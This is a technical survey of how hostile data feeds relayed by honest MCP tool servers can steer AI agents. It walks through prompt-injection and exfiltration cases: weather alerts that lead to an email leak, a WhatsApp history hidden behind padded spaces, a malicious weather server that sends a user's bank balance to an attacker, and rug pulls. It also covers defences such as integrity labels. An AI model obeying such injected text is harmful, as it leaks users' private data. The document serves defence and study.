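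This is a good reply when the user sees the right information and reads it, but hosts often request approval for each step separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared how 15 agent systems request approval and found that most do so for single commands or calls. In the Sacramento example, the user would see three prompts. She could reasonably approve the first, for California weather alerts, and the second, for opening one of her own documents, and only the third would look wrong.

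*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this difficulty with an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and explains their combined consequence. At the third step, such a screen could show her that the email's text came from her private documents, which the agent had opened after reading an outside alert.

People also stop reading prompts when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users chose this setting because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on the files. The reports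 show that many users turn prompts off, but they don't prove that prompts are useless, because a collection of problems can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt hides part of it. Willison describes a demonstration by Invariant Labs, a security company, in which an agent sent a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. The message contained a harmless greeting, a long run of spaces, and then the stolen data. Cursor, the code editor hosting the agent, hid its horizontal scrollbar, so the approval prompt showed only the greeting. The researchers used a malicious server, but Willison points out that an ordinary WhatsApp message from a stranger might lead an agent to do the same through a legitimate server.

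Approval is also much weaker if the developer leaves it to the model to ask. *Breaking the Protocol* tested an instruction telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation. The success rate of attacks across servers fell only from 61.3% to 47.2%. A host that holds every email until the user clicks a button doesn't rely on the model to follow such an instruction.

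Some agents work when nobody is available to approve their actions, and Meta acknowledges that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background. The fruit grower's agent works in the evening so that the grower doesn't have to. Even if it asked for permission to leave the heaters off, the grower would probably agree after seeing the forecast of 4 °C.

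## Is this a separate class of risk or ordinary prompt injection?

Instructions hidden in a weather alert are an indirect prompt injection, but a false temperature is not. It is less clear whether defenders gain anything by treating public feeds as a separate class of risk from malicious servers and hostile web pages. The distinction is useful if defenders then make checks they would otherwise skip.

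### Five attacks and the checks that fit them

An attacker can also reach an agent by writing a malicious server, poisoning a tool's description, changing a server after the user has approved it, or planting text in a web page or document. The table sets these beside the hostile feed:

| Attack | Who is hostile | What they alter | Which check could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile feed, honest server | someone who can write to the data upstream | a record in the feed | a check of every reply |
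| Malicious server | the server's developer | the server's code | a code review before installation |
| Poisoned tool description | the developer, or someone who tampers with the tool list | the text that describes the tool to the model | a scan of the tool list before the model reads it |
| Server that turns hostile after approval | the developer, or someone who takes over the account or web address | the code or descriptions, after the review | a comparison with the approved version |
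| Hostile web page or document | its author or editor | the text of the page | a check of every page |

A tool's description can influence the model before any tool has run. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who writes in a tool's description that the agent must run it after every other tool, as a "security check". The tool then receives all the other tools' results. A scanner can examine the description before the agent starts work.

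Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server turns hostile after approval. Errico and colleagues describe a server whose latest version began leaking the contents of its users' email. Many people always run the latest version, so they got the leaking version as an ordinary update. To guard against this, *MCP-38* recommends that the client store a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of each approved tool definition and ask the user to approve it again if it changes.

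A hash of a tool's name and description doesn't help if only the tool's replies change, and the operator of a remote server can change those alone. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) points out that a compromised server can steer an agent while every message still follows the expected format.

The host then cannot distinguish the hostile server from an honest one relaying a hostile feed. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a malicious server returns a genuine system log and adds the claim that any security problems in it have already been resolved. An outsider who could write to that log could add the same claim, and an honest server would return identical text.

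A hostile feed most closely resembles a hostile web page, because in both cases a legitimate tool delivers an outsider's text. Hostile feeds are a separate class of risk only if they differ from hostile web pages as well as from malicious servers.

### A weather server that was hostile from the start

The malicious weather server in *Trivial Trojans* (July 2025) is easy to confuse with the non-malicious one in the Sacramento example. To show how little skill a theft across servers requires, Nicola Croce and Tobin South added fewer than 25 lines of code to Anthropic's published example of a weather server, which offers forecasts and alerts like the tutorial server.

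The new code consisted of a tool and a prompt. The tool, `send_research_data`, sends whatever the agent gives it to a web page that the attacker can read. The prompt, which in MCP is a ready-made request that a server offers for the user to select, was for personalised weather advice. It presented the user's bank balance as something the agent needed, for instance to decide whether to suggest a taxi or public transport.

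One of the researchers connected this server to Claude for Desktop, along with a legitimate server for his own account at Monzo, a British bank, and selected the prompt. The agent found and called the bank server's balance tool, then sent the balance of £1,469.36, the location and the time to the web page. The setup had taken less than two hours and cost nothing.

Claude for Desktop asked for permission before every call, including the one that sent the data. Croce and South assumed that ordinary users would agree, since each request fitted the story about personalised advice. But the only person who approved the requests already knew about the attack, and the researchers report no success rate. The theft also works only if the victim has connected a bank account and access to it hasn't expired. At Monzo, access expired after 30 hours.

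Vetting could have stopped this attack, because a reviewer who compared the server with the published example would have found that its weather tool sends data to a stranger's web page. A rule that let the server contact only the Weather Service would also have blocked the transfer.

Neither measure helps with the honest server in the Sacramento example, because it has no added lines and contacts only the service it should.

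The two attacks also differ in how the text reaches the model. The researcher selected the prompt himself, so its instructions arrived as part of the user's request. A hostile alert arrives as a tool result, and training makes models less likely to obey commands in tool results. The experiment therefore doesn't indicate how often a hostile feed would succeed.

Only some of Croce and South's recommendations carry over to hostile feeds. They call for signatures and reputation systems for servers, but a legitimate weather server could be signed and well rated and still relay a hostile alert. They also want users to be able to mark a server as sensitive, such as a bank's, and restrict how it works with others. That would help against both hostile servers and hostile feeds, because it limits what the agent can do regardless of who wrote the text.

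### Where published taxonomies put hostile feeds

Research on server security often excludes hostile feeds. Zhao and colleagues, for example, sort attacks into twelve categories by the part of the server that carries them, and assume everyone except the server's developer is benign. Their category for tool output includes hidden instructions and disinformation, so the text could be the same as in a hostile feed, but the attacker is the server's developer.

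*Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, excludes documents that lead an agent to misuse legitimate tools, because they target the AI client rather than the server. This is a fair scope for a study of servers, but it means a server can pass such an assessment without anyone having considered the data it relays.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, takes the opposite approach in entry MCP06:2025 of its list of MCP risks. The entry, *Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads*, puts user input, uploaded files, retrieved documents and metadata into one broad category. A hostile alert fits there easily, although the entry's two examples are a PDF with a command in its title and a document planted in a search database.

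Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, use eight categories and would also count a hostile alert as prompt injection. They reserve "context poisoning" for instructions in a tool's description, while other taxonomies use very similar terms for instructions in the data.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from an industry group whose contributors include Google, IBM and Anthropic, sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories. Hostile feeds fall under "Resource Content Poisoning", in which attackers hide instructions in documents, databases or API responses (the data returned by web services such as the National Weather Service's). The coalition lists this threat under both T4, failures to separate data from control, and T6, missing integrity checks, rather than under T3, input validation, which covers older problems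 such as command injection.

The coalition distinguishes this threat from prompt injection because the instructions are in back-end data rather than in a user's prompt. Yet its definition of prompt injection includes instructions embedded in resources, so a hostile alert fits both categories.

*MCP-38* has the same overlap. Its entries for resource content poisoning (MCP-12) and indirect prompt injection (MCP-20) both list manipulated API responses as an example. *MCP-38* sensibly merges threats that share a root cause and attack surface, and splits threats that have different mechanisms or need different defences. By that rule, MCP-12 and MCP-20 look like candidates for merging, since both concern instructions in data that a tool retrieves.

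The defences *MCP-38* lists for MCP-12 also show that a category designed with documents in mind can overlook live feeds. They include checking content against a hash and raising an alert when it changes unexpectedly. This makes sense for a configuration file, but a weather feed is supposed to change every few minutes, so a changed hash would not by itself suggest tampering.

MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* comes closest to a separate category. This entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers malicious content that an agent's tool retrieves. Altered tools have their own entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*. The data entry includes false information as well as hidden instructions, so a false temperature would fit. However, it describes content that attackers place "on a victim's system", and a hostile alert is normally on the systems of the Weather Service or a reseller.

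| Taxonomy | Instruction hidden in a feed | False value in a feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP | MCP06 | no clear place |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Resource Content Poisoning, under T4 and T6 | no clear place |
| *MCP-38* | MCP-12 and MCP-20 | no clear place |
| Zhao and colleagues | outside the study | outside the study |
| MITRE | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | the same entry |

None of these taxonomies has a category specifically for external feeds. Most have a category that fits instructions hidden in a feed, but only MITRE's has an obvious one for false values.

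### The argument for a separate class

Someone who wants a separate class could argue from four premises:

1. The server passes every review, because neither its code nor its tool descriptions are malicious.
2. Reading a feed is routine, so a person rarely approves it.
3. One altered record reaches every subscriber.
4. Most of the data is structured, so a developer can narrow it at ingress.

If all four hold, the usual checks miss the attack, its reach is unusually wide, and a remedy is available that wouldn't work for other kinds of text.

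The premise about reviews is true of how people usually conduct them. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) notes that a server registry can evaluate only static information when a developer submits a server. But a reviewer could also ask who writes the data, and would then notice the feed. The premise also holds for an honest browser tool or mail server, so it distinguishes feeds from malicious servers but not from web pages.

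Whether users are asked to approve reads depends on the host, and even a careful user approves the request before seeing the data it returns. Scheduled reads get even less supervision. Someone usually has a reason to open a particular web page, but the fruit grower's agent fetches the forecast every evening whether or not anyone is watching.

If *n* agents read an altered record in a feed and each follows it with probability *p*, the attacker can expect *np* successes. With 10,000 subscribers and a success rate of one in a thousand, a single record would produce about ten victims. The actual number could be far from ten because many agents run on the same few models, so the same wording may work on thousands of agents or on almost none.

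A popular web page can reach thousands of agents too, so this is a difference of degree. Wide distribution also gives more people a chance to notice the altered record, as the meteorologists did in Paris.

The strongest reason to separate feeds from web pages is that feeds have a more predictable structure. A web page can contain any text anywhere, but a developer relaying a forecast knows in advance that the temperature is a number and the wind direction comes from a short list. This reason is weaker for weather alerts, which rely on free text, and restricting each field to a number or a short list does not prevent false values.

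### The argument against

The opposing argument is that this is ordinary prompt injection, because an alert, a web page and an email all enter the same model context and can change the agent's next tool call for the same reason. An attacker whose wording works in an email can try it in a flood warning. If the mechanism is the same, a separate name may lead people to assume a difference that isn't there.

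Most of the defences are the same too. OWASP recommends recording where each piece of retrieved text came from, filtering phrases that look like instructions, limiting the agent's tools and requiring human approval for sensitive actions. A host can apply all of these to a weather alert without knowing it came from a feed.

Finer categories can also weaken the defence. A company might start a "feed security" project, install a filter on its weather server and consider the problem solved, while calendar invitations still bring strangers' text into the same context. The overlapping entries in *MCP-38* create a smaller version of this risk, because a team could assign MCP-12 and MCP-20 to two people who each assume the other is handling API responses.

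This argument seems mostly right for hidden instructions, but it fails for false values. A false value would keep the orchard heaters off even if the agent separated data from instructions perfectly. Comparing the value with a second source would help, but that check rarely appears in advice about prompt injection.

### Three hard cases

An attack through a weather blog that an agent reads in a browser is ordinary prompt injection. As with a feed, the browser is trustworthy and a stranger wrote the text. But the blog is entirely free-form prose, and a filter that kept only numbers and fixed values would remove nearly everything worth reading.

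The boundary is less clear if the blogger copies a hostile flood warning from a reseller's feed. The same text then reaches one agent through `get_alerts` and another through the browser, and both models face the same problem. The difference is that the weather server receives the text in a labelled field, which its developer can leave out before it reaches the model.

Suppose the fruit grower replaces the public forecast with an internal network of thermometers in the orchard. The grower now runs the data source, so the feed is no longer external, and it has only one subscriber. The readings are only numbers, so they can carry almost no hidden instructions unless someone can also rename a sensor. A trespasser can still warm a thermometer, and the agent would act on the false reading as before. MITRE's phrase about a victim's system fits this case better than it fits a public feed.

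If a company buys its alerts from a commercial reseller that promises accuracy and pays damages if it fails, all four premises still hold, because the contract doesn't change who can break into the reseller's systems or what the agent does with the text. The contract does give the company the bargaining power to ask for signed records, prompt notice of break-ins or a version without free text, which a user of a free service usually can't demand.

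In all three cases, the risk depends on who can write to the data and how much free-form text it can hold. Whether the source is public, internal or paid poorly predicts the risk.

### What the distinction is useful for

The distinction is most useful for deciding who has to act. Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort 49 attacks by the part of an MCP system that can stop them earliest. They assign prompt injection to the model's provider, injection through files to the host, and injection through a function's return value to the server. All three may work the same way in the model, but different people have the first chance to stop them. With a structured feed, the server's developer has a chance to stop the injection that a browser tool's developer mostly lacks.

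The distinction also helps in reading claims about security products. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compare 13 defences and list eight as covering prompt injection, based on each product's design rather than on tests. Three of the eight (MCP-Scan, Cisco MCP Scanner and MCP-Shield) examine configurations and tool descriptions before anything runs. They may find an instruction in a tool's description, but they never receive the weather alert. A company that chose one of them because it "covers prompt injection" would get no protection from it against a hostile feed.

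The distinction matters little when choosing limits on the agent's other tools, because an agent that can't send mail without approval is safer whether the hostile text came from a feed, a web page or an invitation. We would therefore treat hidden instructions in a feed as indirect prompt injection that a developer can partly remove at ingress, and false values as a separate problem that needs its own checks.

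## How are data sources classified as untrusted?

Whether a weather feed counts as risky depends on whether the concern is secrecy (who may read the data) or integrity (who may write it). The National Weather Service publishes its alerts for everyone, so they rank lowest on any secrecy scale. But a developer can't tell from that ranking who might have altered an alert before it reached the agent.

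### Secrecy and integrity

Engineers worked out rules for both properties for military computers in the 1970s. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) wanted a way to certify that a computer shared by people with different clearances would not leak classified data. They defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information, meaning access without the right clearance or without a need to know.

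The approach gives every program and every file a level, from public up to top secret. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) restates its two main rules:

- A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
- A program may write to a file only if the program's level is no higher than the file's.

The rule on writing stops a program that holds secrets from copying them into a public file. Together, the rules let information move only upward.

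Secrecy rules don't protect a public forecast from tampering, because they allow a program with no clearance to write to a public file. They would even let that program overwrite a top-secret file, since doing so leaks no secret.

Kenneth Biba wrote the 1977 report to fill this gap. He listed "the supplying of false data" among the ways one part of a system can sabotage another. He also separated direct attacks, such as writing to a protected database, from indirect ones, in which the victim uses data that an attacker prepared, much like eating poisoned food. A planted instruction and a false temperature are both indirect attacks by this definition. To stop such attacks, a system has to track the ultimate source of each piece of information and the path it took. For the Sacramento user's flood warning, the source is whoever wrote the text and the path is the ingress.

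Biba's strict policy reverses the secrecy rules. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. His milder low-water mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's trust level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Most proposals for labelling an agent's data resemble this policy.

Since secrecy and integrity vary independently, data can have any of four combinations:

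| | Only the user or operator can write it | Outsiders can write it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Anyone may read it** | a company's opening hours, from its own database | a weather alert |
| **Only some may read it** | the user's notes about her bank accounts | a private email from a stranger |

A single scale can't record both how trustworthy data is and how confidential it is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives an example scale that rises from UNTRUSTED to INTERNAL to CONFIDENTIAL. A stranger's private email is both untrusted and confidential, so a host using this scale would have to drop one of these facts. If it kept the CONFIDENTIAL label, the email would appear to be at the most trusted level.

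### Why published ratings of weather tools differ

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) suggests sorting tools into zones by the kind of data they handle. Publicly available tools can be grouped with public datasets, and the agency gives weather data as an example. Tools that handle health records, financial records or national security information belong in separate zones with explicit access controls.

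The agency warns against trusting the output of any tool, even a vetted one. It says developers should treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, check its length, scan it for forbidden keywords and look for hidden instructions.

The warning is consistent with the zones, because it concerns integrity rather than secrecy, which is what the zones address. But a reader who read only about the zones could conclude that weather tools need little attention. The zones would help against a hostile feed only if the host also kept them in separate sessions, so that text from the public zone never reached an agent with access to the other zones.

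The NSA guidance also uses a weather server as an example to warn that a server's purpose can change. A developer might deploy a simple weather server without restrictions, and someone might later extend it to process information about the people or assets at a location. A secrecy rating assigned at installation would then be wrong.

Snyk, a security company, treats weather tools as a risk to integrity. It audits skills, which are files of instructions that teach an agent how to do a kind of task. In February 2026, Snyk (2026) rated a skill about MCP a medium risk for exposure to third-party content. The skill's sample code includes a `get_weather` tool, which returns responses from a public weather service that could influence what the agent does next. Eight days earlier, Snyk had given the same rating to another skill with a sample weather tool, this one for building MCP servers on Cloudflare,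 a hosting company.

Both tools are teaching examples, and Snyk didn't claim that anyone had tampered with the weather service. The rating reflects whether outsiders' text can reach the agent, without accounting for how hard that text is to alter or what other tools the agent will have.

Spring AI Playground, an application for testing MCP tools and publishing them again under its own controls, comes to a milder result. Spring AI Playground's *MCP Server Safety* describes a scale from L0 to L5, on which external read-only access is "L2 - Low". The application works out a tool's level by adding points:

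- one point if the tool doesn't declare itself read-only
- two points if it is destructive
- one point if it deals with the outside world
- one point off if repeating a call does no harm

Tools also score points for missing documentation and for sending user data. A well-documented, read-only weather tool that interacts with the outside world scores one point, which puts it at L2. If its developer also correctly declares that repeating a request does no harm, the score falls to zero and the tool is rated "L1 - Safe", which Spring AI Playground describes as local operations with no external access.

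These points mostly measure what a tool could do to the outside world. The application scans only tool names and descriptions for planted instructions, so it can't detect a hostile alert. It also lowers a tool's level by one step if a person must approve each call. That makes sense for a tool that deletes files, but a person approving a weather tool's request hasn't yet seen the text it will return.

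*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), a security vendor's proposal, has the host check a signed statement of the sensitivity of the data a server may handle. The scheme is based only on secrecy and gives public data rank 0, so any server with a valid statement is cleared for a weather request. Metere notes that the scheme doesn't control the content that crosses an approved connection.

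| Scheme | What it measures | Result for a weather tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA, zones | how sensitive the data is | belongs with other public tools |
| NSA, outputs | whether the next step may use the text unchecked | untrusted, like all output |
| Snyk | whether outsiders' text can reach the agent | medium risk |
| Spring AI Playground | what could go wrong in connecting and publishing the tool | low risk |
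| Metere | the secrecy level a server has clearance for | the lowest level is enough |

Snyk's ratings and the NSA's rule on outputs are the useful ones for a hostile feed, but neither is precise. If a host treats all output as untrusted, the label no longer distinguishes a government weather service from an anonymous forum.

### What MCP can express

MCP lets a server attach annotations to each tool, four of which describe how the tool behaves. All four are optional, and the protocol has a cautious default for each:

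| Annotation | Question | If missing | For a weather tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false | true |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | true | false |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same inputs? | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with an open world of outside entities? | true | true |

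The first three mainly help a client decide whether to ask the user before a call. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, because it concerns what the call might return. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a client could respond to this hint by checking the output for untrusted content.

Among MCP's tool annotations, `openWorldHint` is the closest to an integrity label, but it is imprecise. A tool that only reads the weather and a tool that only sends mail can both be marked "true", although the first brings in outsiders' text and the second can carry private data out. The maintainers also acknowledge that "external" might mean outside a company's network or outside a single computer. A developer whose server contacts one government service might reasonably call that a closed world and set the annotation to "false". The maintainers advise treating anything that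 counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

Servers write their own annotations, so a dishonest server can supply false ones. When the maintainers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it can't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much to trust it.

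A client loses little by accepting a server's claim that it brings in outside content, since the worst result is unnecessary caution. A claim of a closed world is more dangerous if false, so the client should accept such a claim only if it has another reason to trust the server.

An honest weather server's annotation is accurate but doesn't help much, because the developer wrote it once for the whole tool. The annotation is the same whether a reply contains a genuine alert, a hostile alert or no alert.

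Labels on individual results would be more useful. People at GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a change to MCP, SEP-1913, that would add them. Sam Morrow of GitHub summarised the draft in November 2025 in the discussion of a related proposal, *SEP-1862*. A server could label a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or showing signs of malicious activity, and could name its source. The labels would carry over into later requests. A result that mixes sources, such as a page of search results, could have a separate label for each item.

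Under this proposal, a weather server could return an alert marked as open-world and attributed to the Weather Service or to a reseller. The host could then identify where the server got the text, but not whether someone had changed it further upstream. The malicious-activity mark would help only if the server had detected the attack.

The *Tool Annotations Charter*, which founded a Model Context Protocol group in April 2026 to review such proposals, still listed SEP-1913 as a draft. The group's open questions include whether results should have annotations at all. It can only recommend changes, so a developer who wants these annotations now has to build them into the host or into a gateway between the host and its servers. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) uses a gateway.

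### Two labels and two rules

Security researchers use information-flow control to track data integrity precisely. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, applies this method to agents. In its simplest form, every piece of data *x* has an integrity label ℓ(*x*), either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and U ranks below T.

The first rule covers anything that depends on several inputs. It takes the lowest label among them:

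ℓ(result) = min( ℓ(*x*₁), ℓ(*x*₂), …, ℓ(*x*ₙ) )

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted. *Kairos* (2026) and *SPA* (2026) both use this rule. Costa and colleagues reverse the order of the labels but get the same outcome. They rank untrusted (U) above trusted (T) because their order shows where data may flow, and the result takes the highest label among its inputs.

The second rule covers consequential actions, which are tool calls whose effects the operator wants to protect, such as sending mail or paying a bill. The host permits such a call only if the model chose the tool in a trusted context and every input to the call is trusted:

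min( ℓ(choice of tool), ℓ(input₁), …, ℓ(inputₖ) ) = T

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has a looser version that covers only the decision to make the call. An email could then contain untrusted text, as long as that text didn't influence the decision to send it.

Separate secrecy labels can list the people allowed to read each piece of data. If three people may read one document and two of them may also read another, only those two may read a summary of both. The host then refuses to send data to anyone not on that data's list. In the Sacramento theft, this would stop the email at the third step, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader of her account document. It would not stop a hostile alert from making the agent delete a calendar entry, since deleting an entry sends no data to anyone. Costa and colleagues therefore say the secrecy rule limits the damage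 from prompt injection but does not prevent the injection itself.

The rules carry labels from one piece of data to the next, but someone has to assign the first labels. In *Kairos*, the operator writes a policy in advance that names the trusted sources, and even the user's request is trusted only if the policy lists it. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trusted. This works if the tool server is honest, but a poisoned tool description would also be treated as trusted.

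A data source is classified as untrusted if someone outside the operator's control can write or alter its content, even if that content is probably correct. The National Weather Service is untrusted in this sense because someone other than the operator and the user writes its alerts, although the agency is reputable, has a very good record, and lets few people write to them. Its record is a good reason to show the alerts to the user, but doesn't justify letting them control who receives her email.

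### The labels in a weather request and an email

Suppose the Sacramento user asks about weather alerts, and then asks the agent to email her sister that dinner is at six. The host updates the label of the whole context after each step:

| Step | What the host adds to the context | Label of the addition | Label of the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the developer's instructions | T | T |
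| 2 | her question about alerts | T | T |
| 3 | the model's call to `get_alerts` | T | T |
| 4 | the alerts from the feed | U | **U** |
| 5 | the model's answer | U | U |
| 6 | her request to email her sister | T | U |
| 7 | the model's call to the mail tool | U | U |

The host permits the call in step 3 because the context is still trusted. If reading the weather doesn't count as consequential, the host would permit the call even in an untrusted context. The alerts in step 4 make the context untrusted. Her request in step 6 is trusted on its own, but the model reads it together with the alerts, so the call in step 7 is untrusted. A strict host refuses to send the email, and a more lenient one asks her first.

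The alerts in this example could be genuine and the email harmless, but the host can't determine which words in the context led the model to call the mail tool. The labels would be the same if a hostile alert had contained an instruction to send that email.

The order of her requests matters too. If she had asked for the email first, the host would have sent it and then fetched the alerts.

The untrusted label also spreads to data that would otherwise be trusted. If a user asks the agent to open one of her own documents after it has read an untrusted weather report, the agent makes that tool call from an untrusted context. In the version that Costa and colleagues describe, a tool call's result inherits the call's label, so her document is labeled untrusted.

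### What one weather reading costs

A single forecast therefore blocks or interrupts every consequential action for the rest of the session. In the earlier example with five servers, the calendar and the bank would have the same effect. An agent that does anything useful would be untrusted within minutes. If the host asked for approval each time, people would soon see so many prompts that they would stop reading them.

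Costa and colleagues acknowledge that labelling a model's whole output by its whole context may be too cautious. They cite Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify which messages influenced a response and then have the model regenerate it from those messages alone. The email about dinner needs only her own request, so a version regenerated without the alerts would be trusted. The host could also be designed to keep the alerts out of the context in the first place.

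That works because the email doesn't depend on the weather. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever data the tools return. The fruit grower's task is data dependent, since the agent should turn on the heaters on a freezing night and leave them off on a mild one. Here the rule on consequential actions causes a worse problem than extra prompts:

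- **The forecast is true, at −2 °C.** The agent tries to turn on the heaters. It has just read an untrusted forecast, so the host refuses.
- **The forecast is false, at 4 °C.** The agent makes no call, so the host has nothing to refuse.

The crop freezes in both cases. Integrity labels have an advantage over a detector on false values, because a label depends on who could write the data, not on how the data looks. The false 4 °C is labeled untrusted (U), just as a planted sentence would be. But the rule can only block actions, so it can't stop this attack, which succeeds when the agent does nothing.

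The operator could make an exception for simple values. Costa and colleagues add a data type to each label and rank the types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no value ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy might let an untrusted yes-or-no value influence a consequential action because the attacker controls only one bit.

Fields vary widely in how much information they can carry. A `severity` field with five possible values carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which is too little to encode an attacker's request to forward someone's bank details. A whole-degree temperature between −40 °C and 60 °C has 101 possible values and carries about 6.7 bits. The Weather Service's longest phone message has 360 characters and could carry more than 2,300 bits using the 95 printable characters of basic English text.

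For the grower, however, a single bit is enough to decide whether to run the heaters. If the host reduces the forecast to whether it will freeze tonight and lets that answer control the heaters, the agent works again, but a false forecast can also mislead it again. Limiting the type of a value protects against planted instructions, but the grower would still need a second source to detect a false forecast.

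### Labels per server, per source and per field

The simplest way to classify data sources is to give each server or tool one label. MCP's annotations offer roughly this, and *Parasites in the Toolchain* also sorts tools this way in its survey. The host then needs no information about individual results. But a label for a whole server has to fit its least trustworthy content, so a calendar server is untrusted because it contains strangers' invitations, even when the agent reads an entry the user wrote herself. An operator can label less trustworthy data as untrusted without also restricting entries like hers by attaching labels to smaller pieces of data.

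Costa and colleagues suggest that data can carry a label listing everyone who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the combined data's label lists everyone named in either label. A host could then treat an alert from the Weather Service differently from one that has also passed through a reseller.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds on this with a version of Biba's low-water mark. When a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. An agent that has read an alert from the Weather Service could do only what the user would let the Weather Service do, such as show her a warning. This also addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the agent would no longer use the user's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the alert.

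Labels per source are only as reliable as the record of where the data came from. A reseller that merges several national feeds may not pass on which feed each alert came from, so the host can list only the reseller as the source. The tutorial server also loses information about origin, because it drops the code that marks civil-authority alerts and returns everything as one block of text. The host then has to give the whole block the lowest label that applies to any part of it.

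Labeling each field separately requires structured results, in which each value has its own name. Costa and colleagues attach a label to any part of such a result, and the label covers everything inside that part. Separate labels help most when different parties supply different fields of one record. In a bank payment record, the bank supplies the amount and date while the payer supplies the reference, so the host can trust the amount without trusting the reference.

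A weather alert is different because the same office usually writes every field. An attacker with a forecaster's account can change the `severity` as easily as the `description`, so both are untrusted by origin. Separate labels still help, but only because the fields have different types. The host can show the model the `severity` and withhold the `description`.

| One label per | What the host has to know | Where it goes wrong |
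| --- | --- | --- |
| Server | which tools bring in outside content | distrusts the user's own entries along with strangers' |
| Source | who could have written each result | fails when a reseller or server drops the origin |
| Field | the origin and type of each value | invites trust in values that are short but false |

For a weather server, we would have the host label every value from the feed untrusted because of its source, including the temperature, and record each value's type beside that label. The operator could then let a `severity` grade trigger a notification but require a second reading before a temperature controls the heaters. The host can do this only if the server returns the fields separately, which the tutorial server doesn't.

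## How common is the exposure, and how often do attacks succeed?

The risk from hostile feeds depends on how many tool servers relay outside text, how much hostile text is in circulation, and how often agents follow it. Researchers have measured these three factors in different places and with different methods, so a high figure for one doesn't imply a high figure for another. For example, thousands of servers could relay text that nobody has tampered with, and a hostile instruction does no harm if no model follows it.

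### How many servers relay outside text

The most direct count comes from *Parasites in the Toolchain*, which appeared in September 2025 and which the researchers later revised. They collected 1,360 MCP servers, with 12,230 tools between them, from two public directories and an open-source list. They took only servers that a user can start with a single command, because they planned to run them all. Then they looked for three capabilities, which match the three steps of the theft in Sacramento:

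| Capability | What the tool can do | Tools | Servers | Share of servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External ingestion | fetch text from outside sources that an attacker might control | 487 | 128 | 9.4% |
| Privacy access | read private files, messages or other personal data | 406 | 155 | 11.4% |
| Network access | send text to someone outside | 190 | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one of these | | 1,062 | 370 | 27.2% |

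About two-thirds of the servers in the headline 27.2% bring in no outside text, so the 9.4% figure is the relevant one for hostile feeds.

That figure is probably too low, because the researchers' live test would have missed harmful tools that they couldn't get to run. A language model first sorted the tools by their descriptions, with human reviewers checking its work, and this produced 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had an agent in Cursor call the candidates, and counted only the 1,062 that the chat logs showed doing what their descriptions suggested. But about 30% of the servers needed an account with an outside service that was hard to get, others needed a database or other software that was hard to set up, and several wouldn't run reliably. These problems may be why only 36 of the 152 servers for information retrieval counted as bringing in outside text, although that is their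 purpose.

The researchers sorted the servers into 14 named categories, none of them specifically for weather or other data feeds. The closest categories are probably geospatial and transport, where 2 of 28 servers could bring in outside text, and blockchain and finance, where 13 of 85 could. The study doesn't separate servers that relay short structured records from those that fetch whole web pages.

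Counting servers also doesn't show how many people use each one. One server that fetches web pages has 23.4 million downloads, while another that does the same has 22,800. People also connect several servers at once. For five servers picked at random from this sample, the chance that at least one could bring in outside text would be 1 − (1 − 0.094)⁵, or about 39%. Real users don't pick at random, and the popularity of the fetching server suggests that their chance is higher.

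### What a count of vulnerabilities leaves out

In May 2026, Hou and colleagues published results for a much larger sample of 15,452 server repositories. They analysed the servers' source code without running it. As they assume honest developers, their method should suit the case of a legitimate server that relays a hostile feed. Their program, MCP-BiFlow, looks for outside text in a tool's reply in four steps:

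1. It finds the code that runs when a client calls each tool. Developers register tools in many different ways, so general-purpose scanners often miss this code.
2. It marks the values that come from outside, such as the reply from a web service, the contents of a file or a pod's log.
3. It starts from the value that the tool returns and works backwards through every assignment and helper function that contributed to it.
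4. It keeps the path if this leads back to a marked value, and drops it if a check along the way removes the danger.

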